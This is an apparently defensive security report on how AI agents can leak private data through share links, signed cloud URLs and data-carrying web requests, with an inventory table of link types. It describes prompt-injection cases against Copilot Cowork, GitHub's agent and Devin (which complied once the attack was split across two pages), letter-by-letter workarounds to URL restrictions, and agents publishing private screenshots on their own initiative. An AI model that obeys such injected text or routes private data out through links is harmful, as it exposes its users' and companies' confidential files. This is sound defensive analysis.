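# Bearer URLs and shareable links as a way for AI agents to leak data

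## What a bearer URL is, and why it matters that agents can create one

A bearer URL, also called a capability URL, is a web address that opens a file or page for anyone who has it, with no login. Familiar examples include password-reset links and links to online documents set to "anyone with the link can view." Companies now give AI models tools that read private files and tools that create such links. A model with both can pass a company's data to outsiders without attaching a file. This sometimes happens because an attacker has tricked the model, and sometimes because publishing the data was the easiest way to finish the user's task.

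### Access lists and secret addresses

*Good Practices for Capability URLs*, which Tennison wrote for the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, describes two ways a website can keep a page private. The server can require a password, or a cookie from an earlier login, before it shows the page. Alternatively, the publisher can put the page at an address that nobody could guess and give the address only to people with permission to see the page. Tennison calls this address a "capability URL" because it gives anyone who has it the capability to reach the page.

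Logins usually work together with an access list, which records who may open or change a file. When an employee opens a contract, the server identifies the employee and checks the list before showing the contract. A server that receives a bearer URL checks only that the address is correct, without identifying who is using it. If the employee forwards the bearer URL to a friend, the friend can read the contract instead of being stopped at a login page, and so can anyone the friend sends it to. The owner can remove one person from an access list, but cancelling a bearer URL shuts out everyone who was using it, unless the owner made a separate one for each recipient.

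Designers still have good reasons to choose bearer URLs. Someone who has forgotten a password cannot log in, so a reset has to work without a login. A site that emailed the old password would have to store and send it in plain text. Tennison points out that a reset link can expire after one use and can lead to a page that only makes the user choose a new password. Document sharing poses a similar problem when a user wants comments from colleagues who have no account with the service and do not want one. The user can send them a link, and can make different links for viewing, commenting and editing.

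Tennison also values easy delegation. Someone arranging a meeting between several organisations may not know who should attend from each. If access required accounts, the organiser would have to collect every name first. A bearer URL lets the organiser send one link to one contact in each organisation and trust that contact to pass it on. Access then spreads from person to person without the owner's involvement, which is convenient for a meeting poll but would be alarming if the link opened a payroll file. Web addresses also appear in places that few people treat as confidential, such as browser histories and server logs. An earlier W3C draft advised against making capability URLs the default.

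This report mainly concerns two kinds of bearer URL, share links and signed URLs. A share link comes from an application's sharing function, such as the one in an online document editor. A signed URL comes from cloud storage and carries a cryptographic signature that fixes which file the holder can reach, what they can do with it and when their access ends. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its version a presigned URL. The holder can use it any number of times until it expires, which can be up to seven days after its creation. AWS describes these links as "bearer tokens that grant access to those who possess them" in *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*.

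### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as file access, a command line, a browser, or a company's applications. The developer gives the model a description of each tool. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs, such as a folder's name and an instruction to create a link to it. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.

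That software commonly runs with the permissions of the agent's user. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a May 2026 report, the security company PromptArmor says that Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for its office applications, can read essentially any file that its user can read. When the agent makes a request, the file service applies the user's permissions, whether or not the user initiated the request.

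An agent may well create a bearer URL because someone other than its user instructed it to, through prompt injection. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) defines prompt injection as instructions that someone places in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, to make a model do something its user did not ask for. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the user's request and the document's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, which Willison distinguishes from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades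 a model to break its maker's rules.

Early prompt injections could be blunt commands in a Wikipedia article, but OpenAI reports that newer models are less vulnerable to those. Attackers now use the methods of con artists. One email from 2025 looked like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but included the claim that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. It worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. When PromptArmor tested Copilot Cowork, five malicious lines in an 81-line instruction file succeeded in all five trials. That is a small sample, but an attacker can send the same text to thousands of agents and needs only some of them to comply.

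Exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data.

Willison sees no dependable protection for people who combine tools themselves, other than breaking up the combination, and he considers the outward channel generally the easiest part to remove. That advice depends on recognising every tool that counts as an outward channel, and people quite easily overlook link creation, though they rarely overlook email.

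### Why creating a link amounts to sending

An agent with permission to read a folder and create an open link to it has, in effect, permission to send the folder to anyone. For example, a firm might set up an agent to answer staff questions about its contracts. The administrator lets it read the contracts folder and create links so that staff can open the documents it mentions, but nobody restricts the links to staff. The agent has no email account or browser, and the administrator thinks of it as a reading assistant. Yet with a single tool call it can create a link to the whole folder, and anyone who obtains that link can download all thousand contracts.

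A link leaks nothing until an outsider sees it, so the link still has to reach one. But most agents can write somewhere that other people or systems will read, such as a support ticket or a comment. The contracts themselves never pass through the agent's output, because the outsider fetches them directly from the storage service.

Permission systems often miss data leaks through links because creating a link looks like a change of settings, with no message to inspect and no recipient to check against a list. A signed URL grants access without even changing the storage container's access policy. Any program with valid credentials can create one, and the link will work if those credentials permit the download.

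A presigned URL permits only actions its creator could already perform, but it lets other people perform them. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) argues from the first point that presigned requests "create no new access to data". The link stops working if its creator loses access to the file, and restrictions on the network from which requests may come still apply. Subject to those checks, AWS accepts that anyone who has the signature can use it. This may matter little for a human employee, who can usually email any file they can download. It matters more when an administrator has deliberately withheld email and uploads from an agent, because a link gives the agent another way to share the file.

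MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue's entry *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019, last revised October 2025) classifies creating anonymous file-sharing links, or signed URLs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, as exfiltration. This is the safer classification to adopt for agents.

Even a permission with "read" in its name can let an agent create a link. Programs reach files in Microsoft 365 through an interface called Microsoft Graph, where Files.Read is the narrowest permission that lets a user's program download a file. According to Microsoft's documentation, a program that downloads a file with this permission receives a "preauthenticated download URL", which works without any further proof of identity. Microsoft warns that these URLs may expire within minutes, but that is long enough for an attacker's program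 to use one. An administrator who allows reading but not sharing may believe that the agent cannot create links, even though it receives one with every download.

### Secret links, public shares and data-carrying requests

News reports about agents that leak data "through a URL" describe three different things. One is a secret link, an address containing a secret that unlocks a private file. The file stays where it was, and the leak happens when the wrong person gets the address.

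In a public share, the agent copies data to a place where anyone can find and read it without a secret, such as a public GitHub repository. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 investigation by the security company Glow, found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published this way, mostly screenshots posted by their agents. A public repository is open to anyone who looks, even though it can feel like a secret link when nobody has advertised it. GitHub also offers secret gists (small shared files), which search engines do not show.

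A data-carrying request puts private data in a web address that belongs to the attacker. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the mechanism. Opening a web address sends it to the website, which commonly logs it. An attacker can therefore induce an agent to load an address on the attacker's site with, for example, the user's email address added at the end, and then read the log. Nobody has to click, because loading an image or previewing a link is enough. The method has existed for as long as the chatbots have. Johann Rehberger reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and he recounts the history in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on the blog Embrace The Red.

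A secret link can expose much more data than a web address with the data written into it, because the link is no longer for a large file than for a small one. An address has room for a name or a password, but hardly for a folder of contracts. Willison describes a case from July 2026 in which data leaked through addresses. Anthropic had barred its Claude model from building its own web addresses, but the researcher Ayush Paul got around the rule with a website that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following those links. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

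A defence against one kind of leak may do little against another. ChatGPT automatically loads a URL only if an independent web index has already seen it in public; otherwise it looks for a different source or warns the user. This works well against requests that carry private data in the URL, because such a URL is unlikely to be in the index. But the rule was not designed to stop an agent from posting a working share link in a public comment, and OpenAI limits its guarantee to leaks "through the URL itself" when an agent fetches something.

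Attackers can also combine the routes. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the hijacked Copilot Cowork collected download links for its user's files. It then sent the user a Teams message containing images from the attacker's site, with a download link in the address of each image. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files. Microsoft's documentation listed sending an email and posting in Teams among the actions for which the agent asks permission. Messages to the user's own account were exempt, however, so no step required approval.

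### Attacks and accidents

Agents have shared private data publicly for more than one reason, and the route the data took isn't enough to tell which reason applies. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July 2026 that researchers at the security firm Noma Labs got GitHub's own agent to read a private repository and post the contents in public. They needed only a politely worded issue, the kind of note people use to report a software fault.

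The screenshots that Glow found became public without an attacker's involvement. Developers had asked their agents to show reviewers what a change looked like. The agents worked from a command line and found no way to attach an image to a private code review, so they put the images in public repositories where the reviewers could see them.

Willison's three conditions describe how an attacker can steal data through an agent. An accidental leak needs only two of them, access to private data and a way to send it out, because no hostile text has to reach the agent. Even if a company kept every untrusted document away from its agents, or trained a model that never followed injected instructions, an agent could still accidentally publish the company's unreleased products on GitHub. Limits on what an agent can publish, and on who can open the links it creates, apply to both theft and accidents.

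## List the ways an agent can create a link that outsiders can open

Before limiting link creation, an administrator needs to know all the ways the agent can create links. They can start by listing the credentials the agent can use: the cloud role of the machine it runs on, the tokens that connect it to a document suite or code host, the key files it can read, and any browser where someone has already logged in. This works better than starting from the descriptions of the agent's tools, few of which mention links. The administrator then checks whether the agent could use each credential to create a link that a stranger could open.

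At the firm whose assistant answers staff questions about contracts, the administrator might find a token for the document suite and a cloud role for reading scanned originals. The token permits creating share links and the role permits creating signed URLs, but only the sharing function appears among the assistant's tools.

An administrator can answer many of these questions from documentation and the rest with a short trial. The administrator puts a harmless file beside the private ones, creates a link to it with the agent's credentials, and opens the link in a private browser window on an outside network. The administrator then cancels the link, times how long it keeps working, and searches the logs for its creation and use.

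### How an Amazon S3 presigned URL works

Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. A program identifies itself to S3 with an access key, which has a public identifier and a secret part. The program uses the secret to compute a signature for each request, without sending the secret itself, and S3 makes the same calculation and compares the results. The signature normally travels in a header, a part of the request that users don't see. A presigned URL puts the signature in the address instead, so an ordinary browser can send it.

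AWS's *Authenticating Requests* gives the example of someone sharing a file called test.txt for 24 hours. The calculation, which AWS calls Signature Version 4, has four steps:

1. The program writes out the request that the recipient's browser will send later. This text includes the method (GET, for a download), the file's path, and the server's name, which contains the name of the bucket. It also includes the time of signing and an expiry field, X-Amz-Expires, which gives the link's lifetime in seconds. Here that is 86,400.
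2. The program computes a hash of this text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. It puts the hash into a second text along with the name of the algorithm, the time, and a scope made up of the date, the AWS region and the service.
3. The program derives a signing key from the secret key. It uses HMAC-SHA256, a function that combines a key and a message into a result that nobody can feasibly produce without the key.
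4. The program applies the same function to the second text, using the signing key. The result is the signature, which the program adds to the end of the address.

Steps 3 and 4 look like this, with the key first in each pair of brackets and the message second:

```
signing key = HMAC(HMAC(HMAC(HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date), region), "s3"), "aws4_request")
signature   = HMAC(signing key, second text)
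```

The signature covers the file, the bucket, the method and the expiry, but nothing that identifies the recipient. If someone edits the address to reach a different file or extend the expiry by a week, S3 calculates a different signature and refuses the request.

The signature on a presigned URL does not cover any content sent with the request. The program signs the fixed string UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD instead of a hash of that content. This hardly matters for a download, but anyone who has an upload link can upload anything. AWS warns that the upload replaces any file already stored under that name.

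The program already has everything these steps require, so it can create a presigned URL offline, without sending a request to S3. AWS acknowledges that it therefore cannot control whether these URLs are created, only whether they work. In *Pre-signed at your Service*, the security researcher de Jager (2023) checked both logging systems that cover S3 and found no trace of link creation.

When someone opens the link, S3 checks the signature, the expiry and the signer's permissions. For a download, the signer needs only permission to read the file. De Jager points out that administrators tend to regard read-only access as fairly safe. They may expect an employee to log in from a work laptop with a second factor, but the employee can create a link that works without either.

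### How long presigned URLs last, and what AWS records

The expiry field accepts any value from 1 to 604,800 seconds. The maximum is seven days because a signing key is valid for no longer than that. Links that people create on the S3 website can last at most 12 hours.

The link also stops working when the credentials behind it expire, and agents on cloud machines usually have temporary credentials. On AWS, these last one hour by default for a program that takes on a role, and about six hours for a role attached to a rented server. Even if an agent asked for a seven-day link, AWS would stop accepting it once the credentials expired.

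Switching off the agent's machine doesn't cancel its links. De Jager created a link on a rented server and then deleted the server, and the link kept working for 6 to 6.5 hours. In another test, de Jager created a link through a role that a user had taken on, and it kept working for an hour after the user was deleted. A link signed directly with a user's own key stopped working once the user was deleted.

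Permanent keys are more dangerous than one would expect from the seven-day limit, because a signer can put a future date in the link's address. S3 will reject the link until about that date and then treat it as new. AWS considers this impractical for most purposes because of the wait. The credentials must still be valid on that date, but a permanent key stays valid until someone deactivates it. In one afternoon, an agent with such a key could create a separate link for every week of the coming year. The inventory should therefore record whether each credential is temporary or permanent.

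AWS has no list of presigned URLs, so an administrator can't select one and delete it. To disable a link, the administrator has to remove the signer's permission to read the file, revoke the signer's current sessions, or deactivate its permanent key. Any of these can interrupt other work that depends on the same identity. De Jager found no easy way to revoke a single session, and the standard button revokes every session that began before someone pressed it.

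AWS can record the use of a link in S3's server access logs and in the "data events" of CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. Both cost extra and are off by default. In either log, the value "QueryString" in the authentication field, together with an expiry setting, identifies a request that used a presigned URL. The entry shows which identity signed the link and the network address the request came from, but not who opened the link. The logs can also mislead, because a browser that opens the link may also request the site's icon, which S3 refuses. De Jager's logs therefore showed "AccessDenied" just before a successful download.

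Some AWS services return presigned URLs in response to ordinary requests. For example, AWS Lambda runs small programs on demand, and anyone who requests a program's details receives a link to its code that works for ten minutes. Lambda signs this link on the caller's behalf, so a rule that restricts the caller to the company's network does not apply to the link. An agent with permission to look up Lambda programs therefore belongs in the inventory even if it cannot access any bucket.

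### Google Cloud signed URLs

Google Cloud's *Signed URLs* describes links that work much like Amazon's. They also last up to seven days, and a link can let its holder read, write or delete a particular resource. The signer is usually a service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person. The link stops working when it expires or when someone replaces the key used to sign it.

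A program that has the service account's private key can sign links without contacting Google. A program without the key can use Google's signBlob method. Google Cloud explains that the program sends the text to Google, which signs it and returns the signature. The caller needs the iam.serviceAccounts.signBlob permission, which comes with the Service Account Token Creator role.

This remote method can leave a record. According to Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging*, signBlob requests appear in Data Access logs once an administrator enables those logs for Google's identity service. A company that keeps private keys away from its agents and turns on these logs can see when an agent requests a signature. It may still have to work out what the signature was for, because programs also use signBlob to sign other things.

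With signBlob, the service account needs permission to read the file, but the agent calling the method does not. An agent barred from the payroll bucket could still create a link to a payroll file if it can request signatures from an account that can read the file. The inventory should include every service account whose signatures the agent can request, and the files each account can read.

In a 2025 version of its instructions, Google Cloud warned that a link with a signBlob signature set to last longer than 12 hours might fail early because Google had replaced the key. Early failure can't be relied on, so the inventory should still list the lifetime of these links as seven days.

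### Azure shared access signatures

Microsoft calls the version in its Azure cloud a shared access signature (SAS). Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three types. An account SAS can open several of a storage account's services, including its files, message queues and tables. A service SAS opens a resource in one of those services. A user delegation SAS depends on the permissions of a particular identity in Entra, Microsoft's login system.

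The account key, a master secret for the whole storage account, signs both the account SAS and the service SAS. According to Microsoft's *Create a service SAS for a blob with .NET*, a program can create a service SAS if it has that key or permission to list the account's keys. An agent with permission to list keys can therefore fetch the account key and sign any link of either type.

Azure's account SAS links have no maximum lifetime. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link behind Microsoft's 2023 leak was valid until 2051. Wiz also found that Azure has no record of how many account SAS links exist, because programs create them on their own machines. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) notes that to cancel one, the administrator has to replace the account key, which also cancels every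 other link signed with it. A company may hesitate to do that if its customers depend on some of the other links.

A service SAS can avoid this problem by referring to a stored access policy, a set of rules that Azure keeps on its servers. The administrator can cancel all links that refer to a policy by changing the policy instead of the account key. But the reference is optional, so an agent with the account key could leave it out. Account SAS and user delegation SAS links cannot use these policies.

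Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* sets out two steps for creating this type of link. The program first logs in through Entra and requests a user delegation key from Azure, which lasts up to seven days. It then uses the key to sign any number of links on its own machine. Azure receives the request for the key but is not contacted when the program creates each link.

The holder of such a link can do only what both the link and the identity behind it allow. The link can cover a single file, a container or, in accounts with a folder structure, a directory and everything in it. Its creator can also restrict it to a range of network addresses. *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (ellievail, 2026), a post on Microsoft's storage blog, announced that this type of link now works for those services.

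Microsoft's list of roles that can request the key includes Storage Blob Data Reader, which most people would take for a read-only role. This role allows key requests only if an administrator assigns it at the level of the storage account or above. A reader with access to only one container also needs the Storage Blob Delegator role. Two agents described as "readers" may therefore differ in whether they can create links.

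An administrator can cancel these links by revoking the delegation key or by removing the role of the identity behind them. Microsoft says revoking the key is quicker, but warns that either method may take effect after a delay because Azure caches keys and roles. A link can also carry a correlation ID, which lets a company match its own record of creating the link with Azure's record of its use, but only if the software that creates the link adds and records the ID.

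### Share links, shared chats and published pages

Creating a share link requires a request to the application's server, so the application can record and list the link, and cancel it without affecting anything else. Administrators can therefore manage share links more easily than signed URLs, provided the application offers these functions and someone has turned them on.

When someone shares a Google Drive file with "anyone with the link", Drive changes a setting on the file but keeps its address, so an address in an old email can start working for anyone who reads the email. Microsoft 365 creates a new address, which can have its own expiry date, and its audit log has separate entries for the creation and the use of an open link. In both suites, someone who can edit a file can often share it too, unless the owner or an administrator has prevented this. A link to a folder also exposes files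 added to it later.

A single application may issue links that grant very different permissions. Tennison describes how Doodle, a meeting-poll service, gives the organiser one address for participants and another for changing, closing or deleting the poll. Google Calendar has a private address that reveals everything in a calendar. An agent that can open the calendar's settings page can copy this existing address without creating a link, so a log of new links would not show this. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, keeps a history of the guest passes a user has issued for private images and lets the user expire a pass from that page.

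Many AI assistants let a user share a conversation by link. The shared page typically shows the conversation up to when the user shared it, including any private text the assistant quoted from a file. Restricting access to the file later doesn't affect that copy, so someone has to delete the shared conversation as well. Agents usually don't have a tool for sharing conversations, but an agent that controls the user's browser can click the share button in the user's interface.

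Some assistants can also publish a web page or a small app. A page with figures written into it leaks only those figures, but an app that queries a database whenever someone opens it may keep giving outsiders new data while it stays online. The inventory should record which data sources a published app can reach and whose credentials it uses.

### Public shares

An agent with a code-hosting account can make data public without creating a secret address. It might create a public repository, add files to an existing public one, or make a private repository public. Making a private repository public can expose far more than its current files, because the repository also keeps earlier versions and deleted files. Files attached to a software release are public if the repository is public. The administrator should check each of these permissions separately, since coding agents have published private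 images in public repositories.

GitHub's secret gists look similar but are bearer URLs, because the reader needs the address. Tennison's description dates from when people could create gists without logging in. GitHub ended that in 2018, so an agent now needs an account or a token with permission to create gists. Gists belong to personal accounts, so a company that watches only its own repositories may not notice them.

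To make a storage bucket public, the agent has to change the bucket's access settings. On AWS, CloudTrail records such changes by default, but it does not record the creation of a presigned URL. AWS has blocked public access to new buckets by default since 2023, so the agent would first have to remove the block. Both steps require more than read permission.

Paste sites and file-drop sites have the fewest requirements. Many accept text or files without an account and return a link. An agent can upload with a single command from any machine that can reach the site. The company has no admin page where it can find or remove the upload, and its only record may be an entry in its own network logs.

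### The inventory table

The table is a starting point for an inventory. A company would add a column listing the agents that have each ability and replace general entries with the results of its own tests. Application settings vary by product and subscription, so those rows need the most checking.

| Kind of link | Who can create it | Longest lifetime | What it opens | How to cancel it | Record of creation | Record of use |
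|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 presigned URL | Any program whose AWS credentials can read the file | 7 days, or less if the credentials expire | One file, for one action | Remove the signer's permission, session or key | None | Off by default |
| Google Cloud signed URL | A program with a signing key, or with permission to request signatures | 7 days | One resource, for set actions | Replace the signing key | Only for remote signing, with logging on | With storage access logging on |
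| Azure account SAS | A program that has the account key or can list keys | No limit | One or more storage services | Replace the account key | None | With storage logging on |
| Azure service SAS | A program that has the account key or can list keys | No limit | A resource in one service | Change its stored policy, or replace the account key | None | With storage logging on |
| Azure user delegation SAS | An identity that can request a delegation key, including some readers | 7 days | For file storage: a file, directory or container | Revoke the key or remove the role, with a possible delay | At most the key request | With storage logging on |
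| Document share link | Often anyone who can edit the file | Often no limit unless someone sets one | A file, or a folder and later additions | Turn off the link | Common in business products | Varies by product |
| Shared chat or published page | The user, or an agent with a publishing tool or the user's browser | Often until someone deletes it | The conversation, page or app | Delete or unpublish it | Varies by product | Varies by product |
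| Secret gist | A GitHub account, or a token with gist permission | Until someone deletes it | The gist's files and earlier versions | Delete the gist | Often outside the company's logs | No list of readers |
| Public repository or release | An account that can create or publish repositories | Until someone removes it | All files and earlier versions | Make it private or delete it; copies remain | In the organisation's log, if it owns the repository | Visitor and copy counts |
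| Public bucket (AWS) | An identity that can change access settings | No limit | Every file the setting covers | Reverse the setting | On by default | Off by default |
| Paste or file-drop site | Any program that can reach the site | Set by the site | Whatever the agent uploads | Ask the site, if it allows deletion | Perhaps in network logs | None for the company |

### Powers that an inventory misses

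A shell, or command line, is the easiest tool to overlook because it is described only as a way to run commands. If the machine has cloud credentials, the agent can create a signed URL with the provider's standard software or a few lines of its own code. Removing the "share file" tool doesn't prevent this, and neither does cutting the machine off from the storage service, because signing doesn't require a connection. The agent would still need some way to pass the link on. The administrator should look for any credentials the agent can find, not only those it was meant to use. These include private keys in project folders, passwords in configuration files, and the role that a cloud server provides to any program running on it.

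An agent using a logged-in browser can do almost anything its user can do on those sites. Suppose a company gives the agent a read-only token for its document suite, but also lets it use a browser in which the user can share any document. The agent can then create share links through the browser, where the token's limits don't apply. The application's log will probably attribute each new link to the user, which makes it harder to tell later whether the user or the agent created it. A download button may also create a link. When someone downloads a file from the S3 console, AWS creates a presigned URL that lasts five minutes. For an agent with a browser, the inventory has to cover every site where the browser is logged in and everything the user is allowed to do on each one.

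Connectors, the ready-made integrations between an agent and an application, often group several powers under one harmless-sounding name. An "update file" action may accept a new title, new text and new sharing settings in the same request. GitHub's request for editing a repository's details can change both its description and whether it is public. The administrator should read every input each action accepts, looking for words such as "visibility", "access", "role" and "link". It also helps to check the permission behind the connector, because if it covers sharing, a later version of the connector could add a sharing action without anyone approving new access.

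An agent can expose a file even if it cannot create or change links. If a colleague has already shared a folder through an open link, an agent that copies a contract into that folder gives access to everyone who still has the link. Moving a file there may do the same, because files often take on the sharing settings of their new folder. The inventory therefore needs to include existing open links for every place where the agent can write.

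## Trace how data gets from a private file to an outside reader

An attacker who steals a file through a link needs the agent to create the link, needs to get hold of it, and needs to download the file before the link stops working. These steps can happen hours apart and on different computers. At the firm with the contracts assistant, a theft might go like this:

1. The agent creates the link. A supplier sends a draft contract with hidden instructions in it. The assistant reads the draft while answering a question, then asks the document suite for an open link to the contracts folder.
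2. The link reaches the attacker. The assistant's reply contains an image from the attacker's website, with the link written into the image's address. The user's screen loads the image, and the attacker's server logs the address.
3. The attacker downloads the files. The attacker opens the link at home, and the document suite sends over all thousand contracts.

The agent takes no part in the third step. The contracts travel from the document suite's servers to the attacker's computer without passing through the agent's machine or the firm's network.

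Johann Rehberger carried out all three steps on Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, and described them in Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, published in August 2025. Devin had a tool that opened part of its machine to the internet and returned a public URL, so that users could try out a website it was building. Rehberger used one web page to get Devin to start a small web server offering the machine's files. He used a second page to get it to make that server public and load an image whose address contained the new URL. He then read the URL in a log and browsed the files.

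Devin refused these requests at first, but complied once Rehberger split them across two pages so that neither looked as suspicious. It never asked a person to approve the public URL. This was a single demonstration, so the success rate is unknown. Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition in April 2025, and more than 120 days later he had not been told when it would be fixed. Blocking the image would not have been enough, because Devin could also send data out through its browser and command line, as Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann*.

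### A gigabyte of files or 22 characters

Suppose the contracts come to 1 GB, a billion bytes, and the agent can send data out only by writing it into web addresses. If each address carries 1,500 bytes, the agent needs about 667,000 requests:

```
1,000,000,000 bytes / 1,500 bytes per request = 666,667 requests
```

At one request per second, that takes nearly eight days. In practice it would take longer, because web addresses allow only certain characters. The usual way of encoding arbitrary files in those characters makes them a third longer, which raises the total to about 889,000 requests. If the model composes each address itself, it also has to copy out more than a billion characters correctly.

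Sending a link to the same files takes one request. Much of a share link, such as the name of the service, is the same for everyone, so the attacker needs only the secret part. A secret of 128 bits is far too long to guess. Letters, digits and two punctuation marks give 64 characters that are safe in a web address, and each of them carries 6 bits, because 2 to the power of 6 is 64:

```
128 bits / 6 bits per character = 21.3, so 22 characters
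```

The secret in the link is 22 characters long whether the folder holds one megabyte or a thousand gigabytes. Signed URLs are longer. An Amazon S3 link has a 64-character signature, and temporary credentials add a token that can push the whole URL past a thousand characters. The agent can still send it in one or two requests.

A limit on outgoing volume is therefore a poor defence against stolen links. If the firm allows the assistant's machine to send 10 MB a day, an attacker would need at least 100 days to copy the contracts out through web addresses, but the 22-character secret would use only about 0.0002% of one day's allowance. Any cap low enough to block the secret would also stop the agent from working, because an ordinary request for a web page is many times larger than the secret.

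Limiting the number of requests does not help much either. The secret fits into six requests when split into four-character pieces. Even the letter-by-letter method that Ayush Paul used on Claude would need only 22 page loads on a site with a link for each possible character.

Volume limits are still useful because an agent with a command line can send a gigabyte in a single upload, perhaps to an attacker's account on a service the company permits. A cap would stop or slow that upload.

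Data loss prevention tools, which search outgoing traffic for things like card numbers or passages from confidential documents, have a similar weakness. A link to a contract contains none of the contract's text. The tools could search for links instead, but agents routinely send links to colleagues, so the tools would have to identify which ones let strangers open a file.

The storage service or document suite handles the download, so a company that watches only its own network will miss the large transfer. Any record of the download is in that service's logs.

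### Messages and public posts

The simplest way for an agent to deliver a link is to write it in a message it can send outside the company, such as an email or a reply to a customer's support ticket.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested whether models would leak personal data during simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. The attacker used injected text to ask the model to email them the user's personal data before starting on the user's request. Across 16 tasks and four versions of the injection, models frequently refused to send passwords but often gave away other personal information. Most models were more likely to leak the password when the attacker also asked for an account balance or home address.

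The name an attacker gives a secret also seems to affect whether a model will leak it. Willison describes an August 2025 attack in which the security company Zenity Labs tried to get a coding agent to steal a login token. Models often refuse to steal keys, so the researchers called the token a "rotten apple" and described the characters it began with. A share link works like a password, but people put share links in work emails every day, so a model may have less reason to refuse to send one. This is a guess, since neither test involved share links.

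*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) offers some evidence that agents will use a sharing function when text they read during a task tells them to. Agents told to share a file through an application did so in 86% of trials when the instruction was in the first text they opened, 100% when they had to follow one or two links to reach it, and 43% at four or five links. Agents told to send a file through a collaboration tool did so in only 14% to 29% of trials. All of these rates are multiples of one seventh, which suggests very small samples. Sharing a file also doesn't always mean opening it to everyone, so these results don't show that agents would make a private file public.

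An attacker doesn't need a separate way to receive a share link if the agent posts it somewhere the attacker already watches. For example, an attacker who opens an issue in a public code repository will read the replies, including any share link the agent posts there. If the agent posts the private data itself, as with the screenshots that Glow found, the attacker doesn't need a link.

### Addresses that the agent fetches

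Many agents cannot send email but can open web pages. Researchers have measured data leaks through opening web pages more carefully than leaks by other routes, but the stolen data they studied was passwords and keys.

For *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a small assistant at eBay using qwen2.5:7b, an open model that can run on a good personal computer. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. Before the model answered, the software fetched the page and put its text in the model's input, next to a secret such as an API key, which is a password that a program uses. The page contained an instruction to make a web request with the secret in the address. One version of the instruction described the request as a routine connection check.

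The researchers varied where they put the instruction (the page's title, its description, its main text or the text of a link), whether they served the page directly or through a chain of redirects, and whether they asked for the secret in one piece or in four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). (The figure of about 0.89 in the paper's summary is the rate for redirected pages.) In 95% of the successful attacks, the assistant's reply to the user looked harmless, so checking only the replies would have missed them. In 120 other runs on pages without an injection, the assistant never contacted the attacker's server.

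Splitting the secret made each request look more innocent but made the attack less reliable. The average success rate fell from 99% with one piece to 77% with four, because the model had to keep track of the pieces and make several requests, and it could fail at any step. Runs in which only some of the pieces arrived also counted as successes, so the attacker got all four pieces at most 77% of the time.

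Lan and colleagues also found that splitting reduced the share of runs whose first request contained sensitive data from 97% to 26%. They report 16% for the first three requests together, which contradicts their own definition because those three include the first. The 16% figure is best ignored, though the 26% may be sound.

They then tried several defences against the version with the instruction in the main text, with 30 runs for each:

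| Defence | Runs in which the secret left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions from web pages | 67% |
| Marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| Allowlist of permitted websites | 0% |
| Blocking addresses with words such as "password" or "token" | 0% |
| Blocking values that look random | 0% |

With the allowlist, the model tried to contact the attacker in every run, and the software blocked every attempt because the attacker's site was not on the list. The results for the word and randomness filters are harder to interpret. Attempts fell from 100% of runs to 23% with the word filter and to none with the randomness filter, even though both filters act after the model has written its request and so should not affect how often it tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when something is monitoring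 it, but they do not explain how it would detect the monitoring.

A randomness filter would catch some links and miss others. The one in the experiment blocked values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4 bits per character. Entropy measures how many different characters a text uses and how evenly it uses them. The filter would usually block a 22-character secret from a share link. It would never block an S3 signature that the agent sent by itself, because S3 writes signatures with only 16 different characters, which allow at most 4 bits per character. A four-character piece of any secret is too short for the filter to check.

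The 88% figure is probably too high for most agents that companies use today. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favored the attacker, because the secret was already in the model's input and the assistant had almost no safety instructions. They tested one small model, and OpenAI reports that newer models are less vulnerable to blunt injections. Lan and colleagues argue, but did not test, that stronger models might do worse because they follow instructions better and handle several steps more reliably. Their finding about harmless-looking replies depends less on the model, since any agent can make a request in the background and then write a normal summary.

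### What coding agents can fetch without asking

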